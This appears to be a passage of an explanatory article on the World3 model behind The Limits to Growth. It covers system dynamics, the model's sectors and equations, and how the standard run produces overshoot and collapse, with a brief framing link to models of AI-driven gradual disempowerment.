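# World3, the Limits to Growth controversy, and lessons for models of AI-driven loss of human influence

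## Where the world models came from and how a stock-and-flow model works

World3 is a computer model of the world that calculates how population, industry, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution interact and change between 1900 and 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results in *The Limits to Growth*, a short book for general readers that the policy group Potomac Associates published in 1972.

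The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* was that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. The book added that people could still avoid this, and would have a better chance if they started early.

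Critics attacked the book at once, and the argument over how much of the decline comes from the model's own assumptions has lasted fifty years. The argument now also applies to models of the same type that researchers have begun to build to study gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

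### From control engineering to World3

The method behind World3 came from Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at MIT. During the Second World War he worked on servomechanisms, devices that measure an error and act to correct it. One of them held a ship's radar antenna steady while the ship rolled. A device like this can overcorrect when its information arrives late. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* gives the example of a thermostat whose sensors still register cold after the heater has produced enough heat. The building gets too hot, the cooling then makes it too cold, and the temperature swings for reasons unrelated to the weather.

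Forrester moved to MIT's new management school in 1956 and soon encountered a similar problem in business. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle, which the ordinary business cycle did not account for. Forrester asked the managers how they made their decisions and then worked out the consequences by hand. Lane and Sterman's *Jay Wright Forrester* (2011) describes how he calculated a week's production, shipments and hiring from the current inventory and workforce, updated both, and repeated the calculation for the next week. The swings appeared even when customer demand was constant, because the managers' individually sensible rules combined to amplify small disturbances in orders.

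He set out the approach in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). Its name changed to system dynamics when he turned from companies to cities and then to the world. The method represents a system as stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays, and simulates it step by step.

The Club of Rome had been looking for a way to study what its founder, the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, saw as connected world problems. It invited Forrester to a meeting in Bern in June 1970, where he offered his method. He sketched a first world model on the flight home. Within weeks he had a working version, World2, to show the club's members at a two-week conference at MIT. He published it in *World Dynamics* (1971).

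The Volkswagen Foundation funded a larger study. Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026), in *History of the Club of Rome*, put the grant at $200,000 and credit the German engineer Eduard Pestel with securing it. Forrester was busy with his own book and handed the project to Dennis Meadows, his recent doctoral student, whose team of seventeen developed the prototype into the more detailed World3. The team presented its work at the club's 1971 meeting in Canada, but the club did not like it. In the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025), Randers recalls it as "a total miss". Donella Meadows then wrote a new version for ordinary readers, and the team launched it in Washington in March 1972.

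The full equations appeared two years later, in a technical report. Two updates followed, each with a revised model.

| Year | Publication | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | *World Dynamics* | World2 |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* | World3 |
| 1974 | *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (technical report) | World3 |
| 1992 | *Beyond the Limits* | World3-91 |
| 2004 | *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* | World3-03 |

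Brian Hayes, who translated the original program line by line for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), calls the revisions to the model subtle and notes that the authors repeated their original conclusions. Most of what follows therefore applies to every version.

### Stocks, flows and the update rule

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people, machines or farmland. A flow is a rate that fills or drains a stock, such as births per year or machines scrapped per year. (The original programs call them levels and rates.) A bathtub is the usual picture: the water is the stock, and the tap and the drain control the flows. A stock can change only through its flows, so the whole simulation rests on one line of bookkeeping:

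new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Take a country with 100 machines. Machines produce goods, and some of those goods are new machines, so suppose that each year the country adds 10% to however many it has. Suppose also that 5% of its machines wear out each year. With a time step of one year, the first three steps look like this:

| Step | Old stock | Inflow (10%) | Outflow (5%) | New stock |
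|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 + 1 × (10 − 5) = 105 |
| 2 | 105 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 105 + 1 × (10.5 − 5.25) = 110.25 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 11.03 | 5.51 | 110.25 + 1 × (11.03 − 5.51) = 115.76 |

The flows are in machines per year, so the rule multiplies them by the time step. With half-year steps, the model would add 2.5 machines in the first half-year and 2.56 in the second, ending the year with 105.06 machines instead of 105. Shorter steps approximate a continuous process more closely but require more arithmetic.

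In this table, the stock and the flows determine each other. DYNAMO, the programming language of the original models, handles this circularity as Forrester did in his notebook. It calculates the flows from the current stocks, uses those flows to update the stocks, and repeats.

Deaths per year depend on the size of the population, but also on food per person, medical care and pollution. Quantities like food per person, which a model computes in order to set a flow, are called auxiliary variables. They make up most of World3, which has roughly 150 equations but only 12 for stocks and 21 for flows. Hayes's *American Scientist* column points out that the stock equations have to balance like a set of accounts, so a modeller has little freedom in writing them. Auxiliary equations carry information instead of people or goods and can take almost any mathematical form, so most of the debatable choices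 are in them.

Many auxiliaries take their values from a table function, a relation between two variables given as a short list of points joined by straight lines. World2 has one for the effect of pollution on the death rate. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, assumed that the death rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and rise tenfold at 60 times. If the table held only those two points, the program would calculate a sixfold rise at 40 times the 1970 level, halfway between them. Adding points lets the line approximate a curve. This is convenient because few real relationships are straight lines. More food, for example, lengthens the lives of hungry people far more than the lives of people who already eat enough.

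It is also an easy place to put a guess. For the matching relation in World3, between pollution and life expectancy, *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that global data were meagre. The team drew several possible curves and ran the model with each. The general course of the run hardly changed, so they chose a version they considered cautious, in which ten times the then-current pollution has almost no effect and a hundred times has a large one. Forrester defended this approach on principle. In his account, a system dynamics model comes from what people already know about how a system fits together and how decisions get made in it, not from a statistical fit to past data. He did adjust World2 so that its runs passed through his estimates for 1970.

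### Feedback loops and delays

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes. The machine example has two. More machines mean more output, which means more new machines. This is a reinforcing loop, because it amplifies any change. More machines also mean that more wear out each year, which reduces the stock. This is a balancing loop, because it counteracts any change. The stock grows as long as the reinforcing loop is stronger.

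A reinforcing loop with a constant rate produces exponential growth. The book's example is a bank deposit of $100 at 7% interest, which becomes $107 after a year and $114.49 after two, with each year's interest larger than the last. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so the deposit doubles in about 10 years and the machines, growing at a net 5%, double in about 14.

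Forrester and the Meadows team called reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". These older terms mislead some readers into thinking they mean good and bad. In one of World3's balancing loops, a larger population leaves less food per person, which raises the death rate and reduces the population.

Because the relationships are curved, which loop has the strongest effect can change during a run. While food is plentiful, extra people barely affect the death rate, so the food loop has little effect, but once food is short, the same number of extra people raises deaths sharply. A simulated population can therefore go from growth to decline without a change in the equations or an outside shock.

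The timing of that turn depends on delays. A delay usually occurs because something has to pass through intermediate stocks before its effect appears. The insecticide DDT is a good example. Once sprayed, it moves through air, soil and sea into plankton and then into fish, and each stage fills and empties at its own pace. Randers and Dennis Meadows simulated a world in which DDT use began falling in 1970 and reached zero in 2000. In their calculation, the amount in fish kept rising for 11 years after the cuts began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

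When a balancing loop has a delay, the correction responds to old information, so the system overshoots, running past the point where it should have stopped. In a building with a thermostat, this causes some discomfort. Overshoot does more harm when it damages whatever set the limit. For example, deer with no predators can overgraze their range until the soil erodes and the land can feed fewer deer than before.

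### Structure, parameters and behaviour modes

The 10% and the 5% in the machine example are parameters, numbers that someone could measure better or change. The rule that new machines arrive in proportion to existing ones is a structural assumption, a choice about which links exist and what form they take. Adjusting the 10% does not remove that assumption.

Suppose the country instead builds 10 machines a year, however many it has. The first year is the same as before, with 10 machines built and 5 worn out. The totals after each of the first three years are now 105, 109.75 and 114.26, compared with 105, 110.25 and 115.76 before. The gap by the third year is a little over 1%, so three years of ordinary statistics would probably not show which model was right. After fifty years, the original model has about 1,147 machines and is still growing by 5% a year. The altered model has 192 and is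 approaching 200, where the 10 machines built each year only replace the 10 that wear out.

World3 contains many such choices, and some look like technicalities. One is how to combine the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. If the effects are added, a total loss of health services removes only one contribution, but if they are multiplied, it reduces life expectancy to zero. Hayes found that World3 multiplies them and then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years.

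*The Limits to Growth* used World3 to study behaviour modes, the general shapes of trajectories rather than their exact numbers. A population approaching a limit might level off smoothly, or it might overshoot and then either oscillate or damage the limit and collapse. The book compares this with throwing a ball into the air, where anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall back, but predicting exactly when and where it will land takes precise information about the throw and the wind. World3's graphs were meant to show only the general pattern, and the book disclaims any exact prediction for a particular year. In *New truths begin as heresies*, Lane (2019) therefore insists that the study did not forecast, though Hayes finds it full of blunt statements about the future.

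The modest aim also served to defend the data, which Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, call sparse and imperfect. *The Limits to Growth* argues that the feedback structure decides the behaviour mode, while errors in the numbers mostly shift the date of a collapse or the speed of growth. This is sometimes true in the machine example. If 4% of machines wear out each year instead of 5%, the original model still grows, at 6% a year, and the altered one still levels off, at 250 machines. But if 12% wear out, the original model shrinks by 2% a year and has about 36 machines left after fifty years, even though its structure has not changed. The claim therefore cannot hold for models in general, and only tests on World3 can show whether it holds for World3.

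Even the ball's behaviour mode depends on a number. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that left the ground at more than about 11 kilometres a second would never come back. People can safely predict that a thrown ball will fall because they know roughly how hard an arm can throw. Nobody in 1972 knew the corresponding numbers for the planet nearly so well, and *The Limits to Growth* acknowledged that it could not give a precise upper limit for the earth's capacity to absorb any single kind of pollution.

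## The parts of World3 and how they are connected

World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. WorldDynamics, a modern reimplementation, lists the 149 numbered equations of the 1974 technical report along with their table functions. The fullest list of constants and starting values is in Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, which translates the 2004 version of the model, so a few of those numbers may differ from the 1974 originals. Its capital-output ratio and half-life of pollution match the 1974 values in Thissen's *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models* (1976).

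The five sectors contain 12 stocks:

| Sector | Stock | Value in 1900 | Inflows | Outflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 0–14 | 650 million | births | deaths, ageing |
| | People aged 15–44 | 700 million | ageing | deaths, ageing |
| | People aged 45–64 | 190 million | ageing | deaths, ageing |
| | People aged 65 and over | 60 million | ageing | deaths |
| Capital | Industrial capital | $210 billion | investment | wear |
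| | Service capital | $144 billion | investment | wear |
| Agriculture | Potentially arable land | 2.3 billion hectares | none | clearing for farms |
| | Arable land | 0.9 billion hectares | clearing | erosion, building |
| | Urban and industrial land | 8.2 million hectares | building on farmland | none |
| | Land fertility | 600 kg per hectare a year | regeneration | damage from pollution |
| Resources | Nonrenewable resources | 1 trillion units | none | use |
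| Pollution | Persistent pollution | 25 million units | delayed emissions | natural breakdown |

The program also builds its delays from small hidden stocks. PyWorld3's *The World3 model revisited in Python* counts 29 stocks in total, including these.

### Population

World2 had a single stock for everyone. World3 separates four age groups, so that only people of childbearing age have children and only people of working age count as workers. Half of the 15–44 group are women, and the model spreads each woman's children evenly over 30 years:

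births per year = children per woman × women aged 15–44 ÷ 30

If women in 1900 had five children each, the 350 million of them would have about 58 million births a year.

The number of children per woman lies between a biological maximum and the number parents want, depending on how effective birth control is. With a maximum of 10, a desired family of 4 and birth control that works 90% of the time, the result is 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6 children. The maximum starts at 12 and shrinks when people are in poor health.

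In World3, parents want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, and more when they expect some to die young. Both effects have a 20-year delay. As people become richer and healthier, they therefore keep having large families for a while, and the population grows quickly.

The program calculates deaths by multiplying the number of people in each age group by a mortality rate, which depends on life expectancy. Life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Agriculture, capital and pollution therefore affect population directly, while resources affect it only through the other sectors.

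### Capital

Industrial capital means factories and machines, and it produces all the model's industrial goods:

industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − share of capital obtaining resources) × share of capital in use ÷ capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is 3 years, meaning that $3 of capital produces $1 of goods a year. In 1900, 5% of capital goes to obtaining resources and the rest is fully in use, so $210 billion of capital produces $66.5 billion of output a year (210 × 0.95 ÷ 3).

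The share of capital in use drops below 1 if there are too few workers to run the machines. World3 has eleven equations for jobs and the labour force, but they have no effect in the standard run. Thissen found that workers outnumber jobs for almost the whole run, so the share stays at 1 and an analyst can ignore these equations.

Output then goes to four uses. Consumption takes a fixed 43%. Agriculture and services each have a table that compares what people are getting with a target, and the target rises with income. When food per person is exactly on target, agriculture takes 10% of output. At half the target it takes 20%. Services also take 10% when they are on target. Industry gets the remainder:

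reinvestment share = 1 − consumption share − services share − agriculture share

With food and services on target, this leaves 37%. Industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, so its growth rate is:

growth rate = reinvestment share × 0.95 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 14

A food shortage can slow industrial growth without any problem within industry itself. At a reinvestment share of 37%, industrial capital grows by 4.6% a year. If food per person falls to half its target, the share drops to 27% and growth to 1.4%. Below a share of about 23%, investment no longer replaces all the capital that wears out, so the stock shrinks.

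The order of the claims is a structural assumption. A modeller could just as well have protected investment and let consumption take the remainder. The equation also allows the reinvestment share to become negative. With no food and no services, the tables assign 40% of output to agriculture and 30% to services, which together with consumption comes to 113%, so the reinvestment share would be −13%.

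Service capital includes schools and hospitals. It lasts 20 years and has a capital-output ratio of 1, so the $144 billion of it in 1900 produces $144 billion of services a year, or $90 per person.

### Agriculture

Food production depends on how much land farmers work and how much each hectare yields:

food = arable land × yield per hectare × 0.7 × 0.9

The 0.7 is the fraction of the land that farmers harvest, and the 0.9 allows for a 10% loss in processing. Yield is the land's fertility multiplied by one factor for agricultural inputs, such as fertilizer, and another for air pollution.

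In World3's table for inputs, spending has strongly diminishing returns. Spending $40 a hectare triples the yield, but the next $40 only raises it to 3.8 times the original, and a tenfold yield takes $1,000. The model's farmers spend about $5 a hectare in 1900, which gives about 269 kg of food per person a year, compared with a subsistence level of 230 kg.

New land also becomes more expensive. Clearing a hectare costs about $270 in 1900 and $7,400 by the time only a tenth of the world's potential farmland is left to clear. The program divides agricultural investment between clearing land and buying inputs by comparing how much more food another dollar spent on each would produce.

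In the model, intensive farming damages land in two ways. Land that yields four times its natural output wears out in 16% of the normal time. Agricultural inputs also produce pollution, which reduces fertility. At ten times the 1970 level of pollution, land loses 10% of its fertility each year. Farmers can use part of their inputs to maintain the land, which speeds up recovery, but they do less of this when food is short.

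Erosion and building on farmland make the diagram of the sector look complicated, but Thissen found that these losses are small compared with clearing and that leaving them out hardly changes the standard run. Agriculture mostly responds to three outside influences: investment from industry, the number of people to feed, and pollution.

### Nonrenewable resources

This is the simplest sector. One stock stands for every ore and fuel, a simplification that critics attacked, and it can only go down. The yearly use is:

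resource use = population × resource use per person

In World3, a table sets resource use per person according to industrial output per person. Use is 0.85 units when output is $200 and 2.6 units at $400, and it levels off at 7 units from $1,400 upwards.

The formula seems to give population a large role, but Thissen showed that most of this disappears. Output per person stays below $500 throughout the standard run, and in that range the table is close to a straight line through zero. If use per person is a constant times output per person, then:

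resource use ≈ population × constant × (industrial output ÷ population) = constant × industrial output

Population cancels out, so a world with twice as many people and the same total output would use about the same amount of resources. The approximation is rough, since raising output from $200 to $400 per person triples resource use instead of doubling it, but it shows that a few values in a table can cancel an effect that an equation appears to include.

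Depletion affects the rest of the model by making resources harder to obtain, which ties up capital:

| Resources remaining | Share of capital obtaining resources | Yearly output from $300 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | $95 |
| 50% | 10% | $90 |
| 40% | 20% | $80 |
| 30% | 50% | $50 |
| 20% | 70% | $30 |
| 10% | 90% | $10 |
| 0% | 100% | $0 |

Industry can extract the first 40% of the stock at no extra cost. After that, the cost climbs quickly, which is how depletion ends industrial growth in the standard run.

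### Persistent pollution

Persistent pollution means long-lived substances such as pesticides and nuclear waste, which the model again combines into one stock. Industry generates this pollution in proportion to resource use, and agriculture generates it in proportion to agricultural inputs. Resource use roughly follows industrial output, so industry's pollution does too.

What industry and farms emit does not reach the stock at once. It passes through a delay of 20 years with three stages:

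change in stage 1 per year = 3 × (pollution generated − stage 1) ÷ 20

change in stage 2 per year = 3 × (stage 1 − stage 2) ÷ 20

change in stage 3 per year = 3 × (stage 2 − stage 3) ÷ 20

The value of stage 3 is the flow into the stock. Suppose emissions jump from zero to 100 units a year and stay there. After 10 years, only 19 units a year are reaching the stock. The flow rises to 58 units a year after 20 years and 94 after 40. If emissions then stop, the flow falls just as gradually, so harmful amounts can keep arriving for decades.

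Once pollution has arrived, it breaks down quickly. The outflow is:

breakdown = persistent pollution ÷ (1.4 × half-life)

The half-life is 1.5 years at the 1970 level of pollution, and multiplying it by 1.4 gives an average lifetime of 2.1 years. Heavier pollution slows the breakdown, but the half-life doubles only when pollution reaches 26 times the 1970 level. Almost all of the sector's slowness therefore comes from the transmission delay.

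The pollution stock affects life expectancy and land fertility. The model treats the effect of air pollution on crops separately. This effect depends directly on industrial output, without passing through the stock or the delay, and begins only when output exceeds ten times its 1970 value.

### Which sectors drive the others

In principle, almost everything in World3 affects almost everything else. To find out which links matter in a run, Thissen, who worked in a control engineering group at Eindhoven University of Technology, changed the value of one stock midway through the standard run and watched what followed.

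Doubling industrial capital in 1970 considerably changed later capital and pollution, but population hardly responded during the model's growth phase. Multiplying persistent pollution by ten in the same year made only a minor difference, which faded within about ten years as the extra pollution broke down and industrial emissions again determined the level.

He concluded that capital and resources together behave almost independently of the other sectors and determine their course, and he called this pair the model's "central power station". Agriculture affects the pair by taking a share of output, but only weakly under standard-run conditions.

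His result applies to the standard run. A link that has no effect in that run can become important under other assumptions. For instance, labour would limit output if jobs outnumbered workers by a large enough margin.

### Where the modellers had a choice

World3 has roughly 150 equations and, by Hayes's count in American Scientist, more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Some of these values are unused in any one run. Many constants and tables come in pairs, one for the years before a policy change and one for the years after. A user who wants no policy change can set it far in the future, as Wolfram does by using the year 4000.

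The team made few of its choices in the stock equations, because those equations have to balance. When land is cleared, the program subtracts it from potentially arable land and adds it to arable land. When a child turns 15, the program moves one person to the next age group.

This rule does not apply to auxiliary variables, because using information in one place does not leave less of it for another. Food per person can raise the death rate and redirect investment at the same time, and the two effects do not have to balance. The law that one hectare cleared is one hectare gained does not determine the cost of clearing it, which World3 sets with a table of eleven numbers.

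The division of industrial output is a partial exception. Its four shares are auxiliaries, but they describe real goods, so they have to add up to 100%. The modeller can still choose how to make them add up.

Hayes experimented with a ready-made version of the model in 1993. He later translated it into JavaScript himself to see how the parts fitted together. The original is hard to follow from top to bottom because a DYNAMO program is a list of relationships between variables, with names like FIALD, and the compiler works out the order of calculation. A copy of Hayes's version, the online *Limits to Growth*, runs in a browser.

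He kept finding places where the model could have been more detailed. For example, health services might affect the young through vaccination and the old through nursing homes, but World3 uses a single effect for everyone. He doubted that adding such details would improve the model, and he saw no obvious point to stop adding them.

### From service capital to deaths

Hayes used health care to show how long a path through the auxiliaries can be. The idea behind it is that services include medicine and medicine keeps people alive. In the program, the path runs as follows:

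1. Service capital produces services, and dividing these by population gives services per person.
2. A table with nine entries gives the part that goes to health: $20 per person when services are $250, and $50 when they are $500.
3. A 20-year delay turns health spending into "effective" health services. Each year, the effective amount moves one-twentieth of the way towards current spending.
4. A second table turns effective health services into a multiplier on life expectancy.
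5. The program multiplies this with the effects of food, pollution and crowding to get life expectancy.
6. Four more tables turn life expectancy into a mortality rate for each age group, and multiplying by the number of people in the group gives deaths.

The fifth step is:

life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × pollution × crowding

Each of the four effects equals 1 when it makes no difference. The starting values for 1900 give 1.034 for food, 1.036 for health services, almost exactly 1 for pollution and 0.935 for crowding. The effects nearly cancel, and life expectancy is 28.0 years.

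To see the whole path at work, take a later and richer world with $500 of services per person and twice the subsistence amount of food, which gives a food multiplier of 1.2. Let pollution and crowding have no effect. Then remove half of the service capital and hold everything else constant:

| | Before | 20 years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services per person | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Health spending per person | $50 | $20 | $20 |
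| Effective health services per person | $50 | $31 | $20 |
| Health multiplier | 1.70 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 57.1 | 50.7 | 47.0 |
| Yearly deaths per 1,000 children under 15 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 18.1 |

Halving service capital eventually raises child mortality by about three-quarters, but a good part of the increase comes more than 20 years after the loss.

In the fourth step, the program uses two versions of the health table and switches from one to the other in 1940, presumably to represent modern medicine. At $20 of effective health services, the switch raises the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.4, which adds 27% to life expectancy. Hayes traced a visible break in the model's life-expectancy curve to this switch.

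#### Multiplying or adding

World3's health table starts at 1, so a total loss of health services removes only the benefit of medicine and does not reduce life expectancy to zero. This choice still makes a large difference.

The best health services in World3's table double life expectancy, so people who have them and just enough food for subsistence live 28 × 2 = 56 years. An additive rule could give the same answer by adding 28 years for health services to a base of 28. If their food is then halved, World3's table gives a food multiplier of 0.5, and multiplication cuts life expectancy to 28 years. If the additive rule instead subtracts the 14 years that people without health services would lose from the same shortage, life expectancy falls only to 42.

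| Rule | Life expectancy before (years) | Life expectancy after (years) | Yearly deaths per 1,000 children after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 56 | 28 | 40.6 |
| Adding | 56 | 42 | 22.5 |

The two rules agree until the shortage, when multiplication produces almost twice as many child deaths as the other rule. Under multiplication, a famine halves life expectancy, so people with good health care lose more years because they started with a longer life expectancy.

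Adding also has problems, since it can produce a negative life expectancy. If food is at half of subsistence, pollution is at a hundred times its 1970 level and there are no health services, the additive rule gives −8.4 years, while multiplying gives 2.8. Neither rule accounts for interactions between these influences, such as hunger making people more likely to die of an infection.

Forrester had already multiplied separate influences on the death rate in World2. According to Dawes (2023) in *Computational modelling and sustainable development*, Forrester admitted that this could cause trouble and hoped the model would stay out of conditions where the combined effect became unrealistic. But several influences are likely to move far from normal at once in a collapse, so the multiplication matters most in the conditions he hoped to avoid.

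#### The limits of 20 and 80 years

The food table starts at zero, so multiplication can reduce life expectancy to zero in a famine. The limits that Hayes described are the two ends of the mortality tables in the equations that WorldDynamics lists. If life expectancy falls below 20 years, the program keeps using the mortality rates for 20, so further falls don't raise mortality.

The 80-year upper limit rarely matters, because the best food and health services in the tables give a life expectancy of 28 × 1.4 × 2 = 78.4 years. Only a small increase for city life at moderate levels of industry could raise it above 80.

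Mortality rates in World3 stop rising once life expectancy falls to 20 years. At that limit they are 5.7% a year for children, 2.7% for people aged 15–44, 5.6% for those aged 45–64 and 13% for anyone older. With the age structure of 1900, a world with no food at all would therefore lose 4.6% of its people in a year. Even with no births, a population dying at that rate would take about 15 years to halve. Births can fall to zero because the table that links fertility to health continues down to a life expectancy of zero, where nobody has children.

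## How overshoot and collapse arise in the model

In World3's standard run, which later papers call business as usual (BAU), population and industry grow for more than a century and then fall steeply, without a war, an epidemic or any other outside shock. *The Limits to Growth* attributes this to exponential growth, physical limits and delays acting together. The equations are simple enough to show what each factor contributes, and much of the collapse comes from a few equations for industrial capital and resources.

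### Growth, limits and delays

Growth in World3 comes from two reinforcing loops. Children grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machines for more factories. The second loop matters more, because population keeps growing only while the economy that supports it does. When Thissen held industrial output, services, food and pollution constant, population stopped growing exponentially and drifted towards a level that depended mainly on the food supply.

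A limit alone need not cause a collapse. If the food supply stayed constant, a population could rise to the size that supply could feed and stay there. In World3, growth also lowers the limits. Industry uses up the resources it depends on, intensive farming wears out land, and heavy pollution slows the breakdown of pollution. As a result, the world can support less after the peak than before it.

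Delays allow growth to pass a limit before feedback slows it. Children take about 15 years to reach reproductive age, and some carcinogens take up to 20 years to cause illness. Because of its age structure, a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below the replacement level.

A delay does more harm when growth is faster. If an effect takes 20 years to become visible, an activity growing by 0.5% a year will be only 10% larger by then, while one growing by 5% a year will be 2.7 times as large. The Meadows team compared this to a blindfolded driver who steers by a passenger's instructions and must slow down to do so safely.

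### The standard run in order

From 1900 to 1970, the simulated population rises from 1.6 to 3.5 billion, roughly as it did in reality. Industrial output, food and services per person all grow exponentially. About 95% of the resources are still in the ground in 1970. The team assumed that these would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which it considered optimistic.

Resource use rises above that rate as industrial output grows. As the best mines run out, industry has to put more of its capital into obtaining resources, which leaves less capital for making goods and therefore less output to reinvest. Eventually, investment no longer replaces all the machines that wear out, and industrial capital starts to shrink.

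Farming and services depend on industrial goods, so they decline next. Service capital lasts 20 years on average, so if all investment stopped, half of it would remain after about 14 years. Agricultural inputs such as fertilizer last only 2 years on average in Wolfram's version, so half of them would be gone within a year and a half. Because inputs have diminishing returns, the first cuts reduce food production only slightly, while the last cuts reduce it a great deal.

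Population peaks last. Thissen doubled all the inputs to the population sector at once and found that population adjusted with a time constant of about 70 years, while the agricultural sector reacted to a similar change almost immediately. In the standard run, population therefore keeps rising for some time after industry peaks. Then the lack of food and health services pushes up the death rate.

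The Meadows team trusted each run only up to the point where growth ends. The model assumes that people in a collapsing world would still choose their family size and divide their spending as they did during growth, and the team did not believe this. So the steepness of the fall is the least reliable part of every graph.

### When investment no longer covers wear

A short equation gives the turning point for industry. The growth rate of industrial capital worked out earlier assumed that obtaining resources takes 5% of the capital. If that share can vary, the equations that WorldDynamics lists give:

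growth rate of industrial capital = s(1 − f)/v − 1/L

The first term is investment per dollar of capital, and the second is wear. Here s is the share of output that industry reinvests, f is the share of capital used to obtain resources, v is the capital-output ratio (3 years), and L is the average lifetime of capital (14 years). World3 has no fixed value for s, which is 0.37 when food and services are exactly on target. An illustrative value of 0.30, for a world where they need somewhat more, gives:

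0.30 × 0.95 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 14 = 0.095 − 0.071 = 0.024

Industrial capital grows by about 2.4% a year as long as obtaining resources takes 5% of it. Growth stops when that share, f, reaches 1 − v/(sL) = 1 − 3/4.2, or about 29%.

According to World3's table for extraction costs, f reaches 0.29 and industry stops growing when 37% of the resources are still in the ground. Changing s hardly moves this point. With s at 0.37, growth continues until f is 0.42, but costs are rising so steeply by then that 33% of the resources are still left.

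The equation also shows how a food shortage speeds up the decline. When f is 0.20, capital still grows by 0.9% a year. If another tenth of industrial output then goes to agriculture, s drops to 0.20 and capital shrinks by 1.8% a year. With no investment, capital would shrink by 7.1% a year and halve in about ten years.

Growth is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to changes in either. If v were 4 instead of 3, the illustrative economy would not grow. Thissen made the same change in World3, and it considerably altered the other sectors too.

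### The same collapse with two stocks

Thissen (1976), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, concluded that growth followed by decline comes from only a few assumptions in the capital and resource sector. A rough calculation with two stocks, industrial capital and resources, supports this. It starts in 1970 with 95% of the resources left, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Resource use is proportional to industrial output, s stays at 0.30, and f follows World3's table.

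| Year | Resources left | Capital obtaining resources | Growth of capital per year | Capital (1970 = 1) | Output (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 95% | 5% | 2.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2019 | 60% | 5% | 2.4% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 1.9% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 2034 | 40% | 20% | 0.9% | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 2044 | 30% | 50% | −2.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 2067 | 20% | 70% | −4.1% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The shape is the same as in World3, but the years differ. For 49 years, depletion has no visible effect. Industry then uses the next fifth of the original resource stock in 15 years. Output peaks around 2029, about seven years before capital does, because extraction takes a growing share of capital while capital is still increasing.

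The calculation contains no people, food, pollution or delays, so delays can't be what brings industry down in the standard run. Industry falls because the resource stock can only shrink and the last part of it is expensive to extract, which is one reason critics objected that the modellers had built the collapse in. Delays do explain why population overshoots, and they matter more when pollution is the limit.

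Thissen also inferred from the same equations that faster growth brings an earlier decline, because total output over all time is capped if each unit of output uses a fixed amount of resources. In the two-stock calculation, raising s from 0.30 to 0.37 brings the peak in output forward from about 2029 to about 2014 and raises it from 3.6 to 6.2 times the 1970 level.

### Doubled resources and the pollution crisis

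The world may have more resources than the team assumed in the standard run. In the run that later papers call BAU2, the team doubled the 1900 resource stock and changed nothing else. In the two-stock calculation, doubling the stock postpones the rise in extraction costs by only about 25 years, from 2019 to 2043. By 2043, capital is 5.7 times its 1970 level, compared with 3.2 times in 2019 when costs rise without the doubling.

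In World3, pollution from this larger industry rises suddenly, food production drops, and the death rate jumps. Hayes dates resource exhaustion in the standard run to the middle of the 21st century and the pollution crisis in BAU2 to a few decades later. BAU2 also ends with resources severely depleted, despite its larger supply.

The suddenness comes from the half-life of pollution, which lengthens as pollution builds up. The table below gives the pollution level at which breakdown would balance each yearly inflow. An inflow of 1 is the amount that would break down each year at the 1970 level of pollution. The fertility column uses Thissen's formula for the level at which damage and regeneration balance, and assumes people have just enough food for subsistence.

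| Pollution arriving per year | Eventual pollution level (1970 = 1) | Land fertility left | Effect on life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93% | × 1.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 68% | × 0.99 |
| 10 | 16 | 36% | × 0.98 |
| 15 | 36 | 20% | × 0.92 |
| 20 | 96 | 20% | × 0.28 |

Raising the inflow from 5 to 10 adds 10 units to the eventual level, while raising it from 15 to 20 adds 60. At an inflow of 25, the eventual level would be more than a thousand times the 1970 level.

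Pollution harms farming long before it kills many people directly. At an inflow of 10, land has lost almost two-thirds of its fertility, but pollution has directly reduced life expectancy by only 2%. Because of the 20-year transmission delay, much of the pollution from recent industrial growth has yet to take effect when yields begin to fall.

### Lifting one limit after another

The team next tested a series of technologies, all introduced in 1975. It started with nuclear power, which it assumed would double the usable resources and make recycling cheap enough to cut the new resources used per unit of output by three quarters. It then added remedies for whatever had ended growth in the previous run.

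| Technologies | What ends growth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlimited" resources | Pollution | Population peaks near its BAU2 level, then falls faster and further |
| Unlimited resources and pollution control | Food | Farmland runs out, and farming takes investment away from industry |
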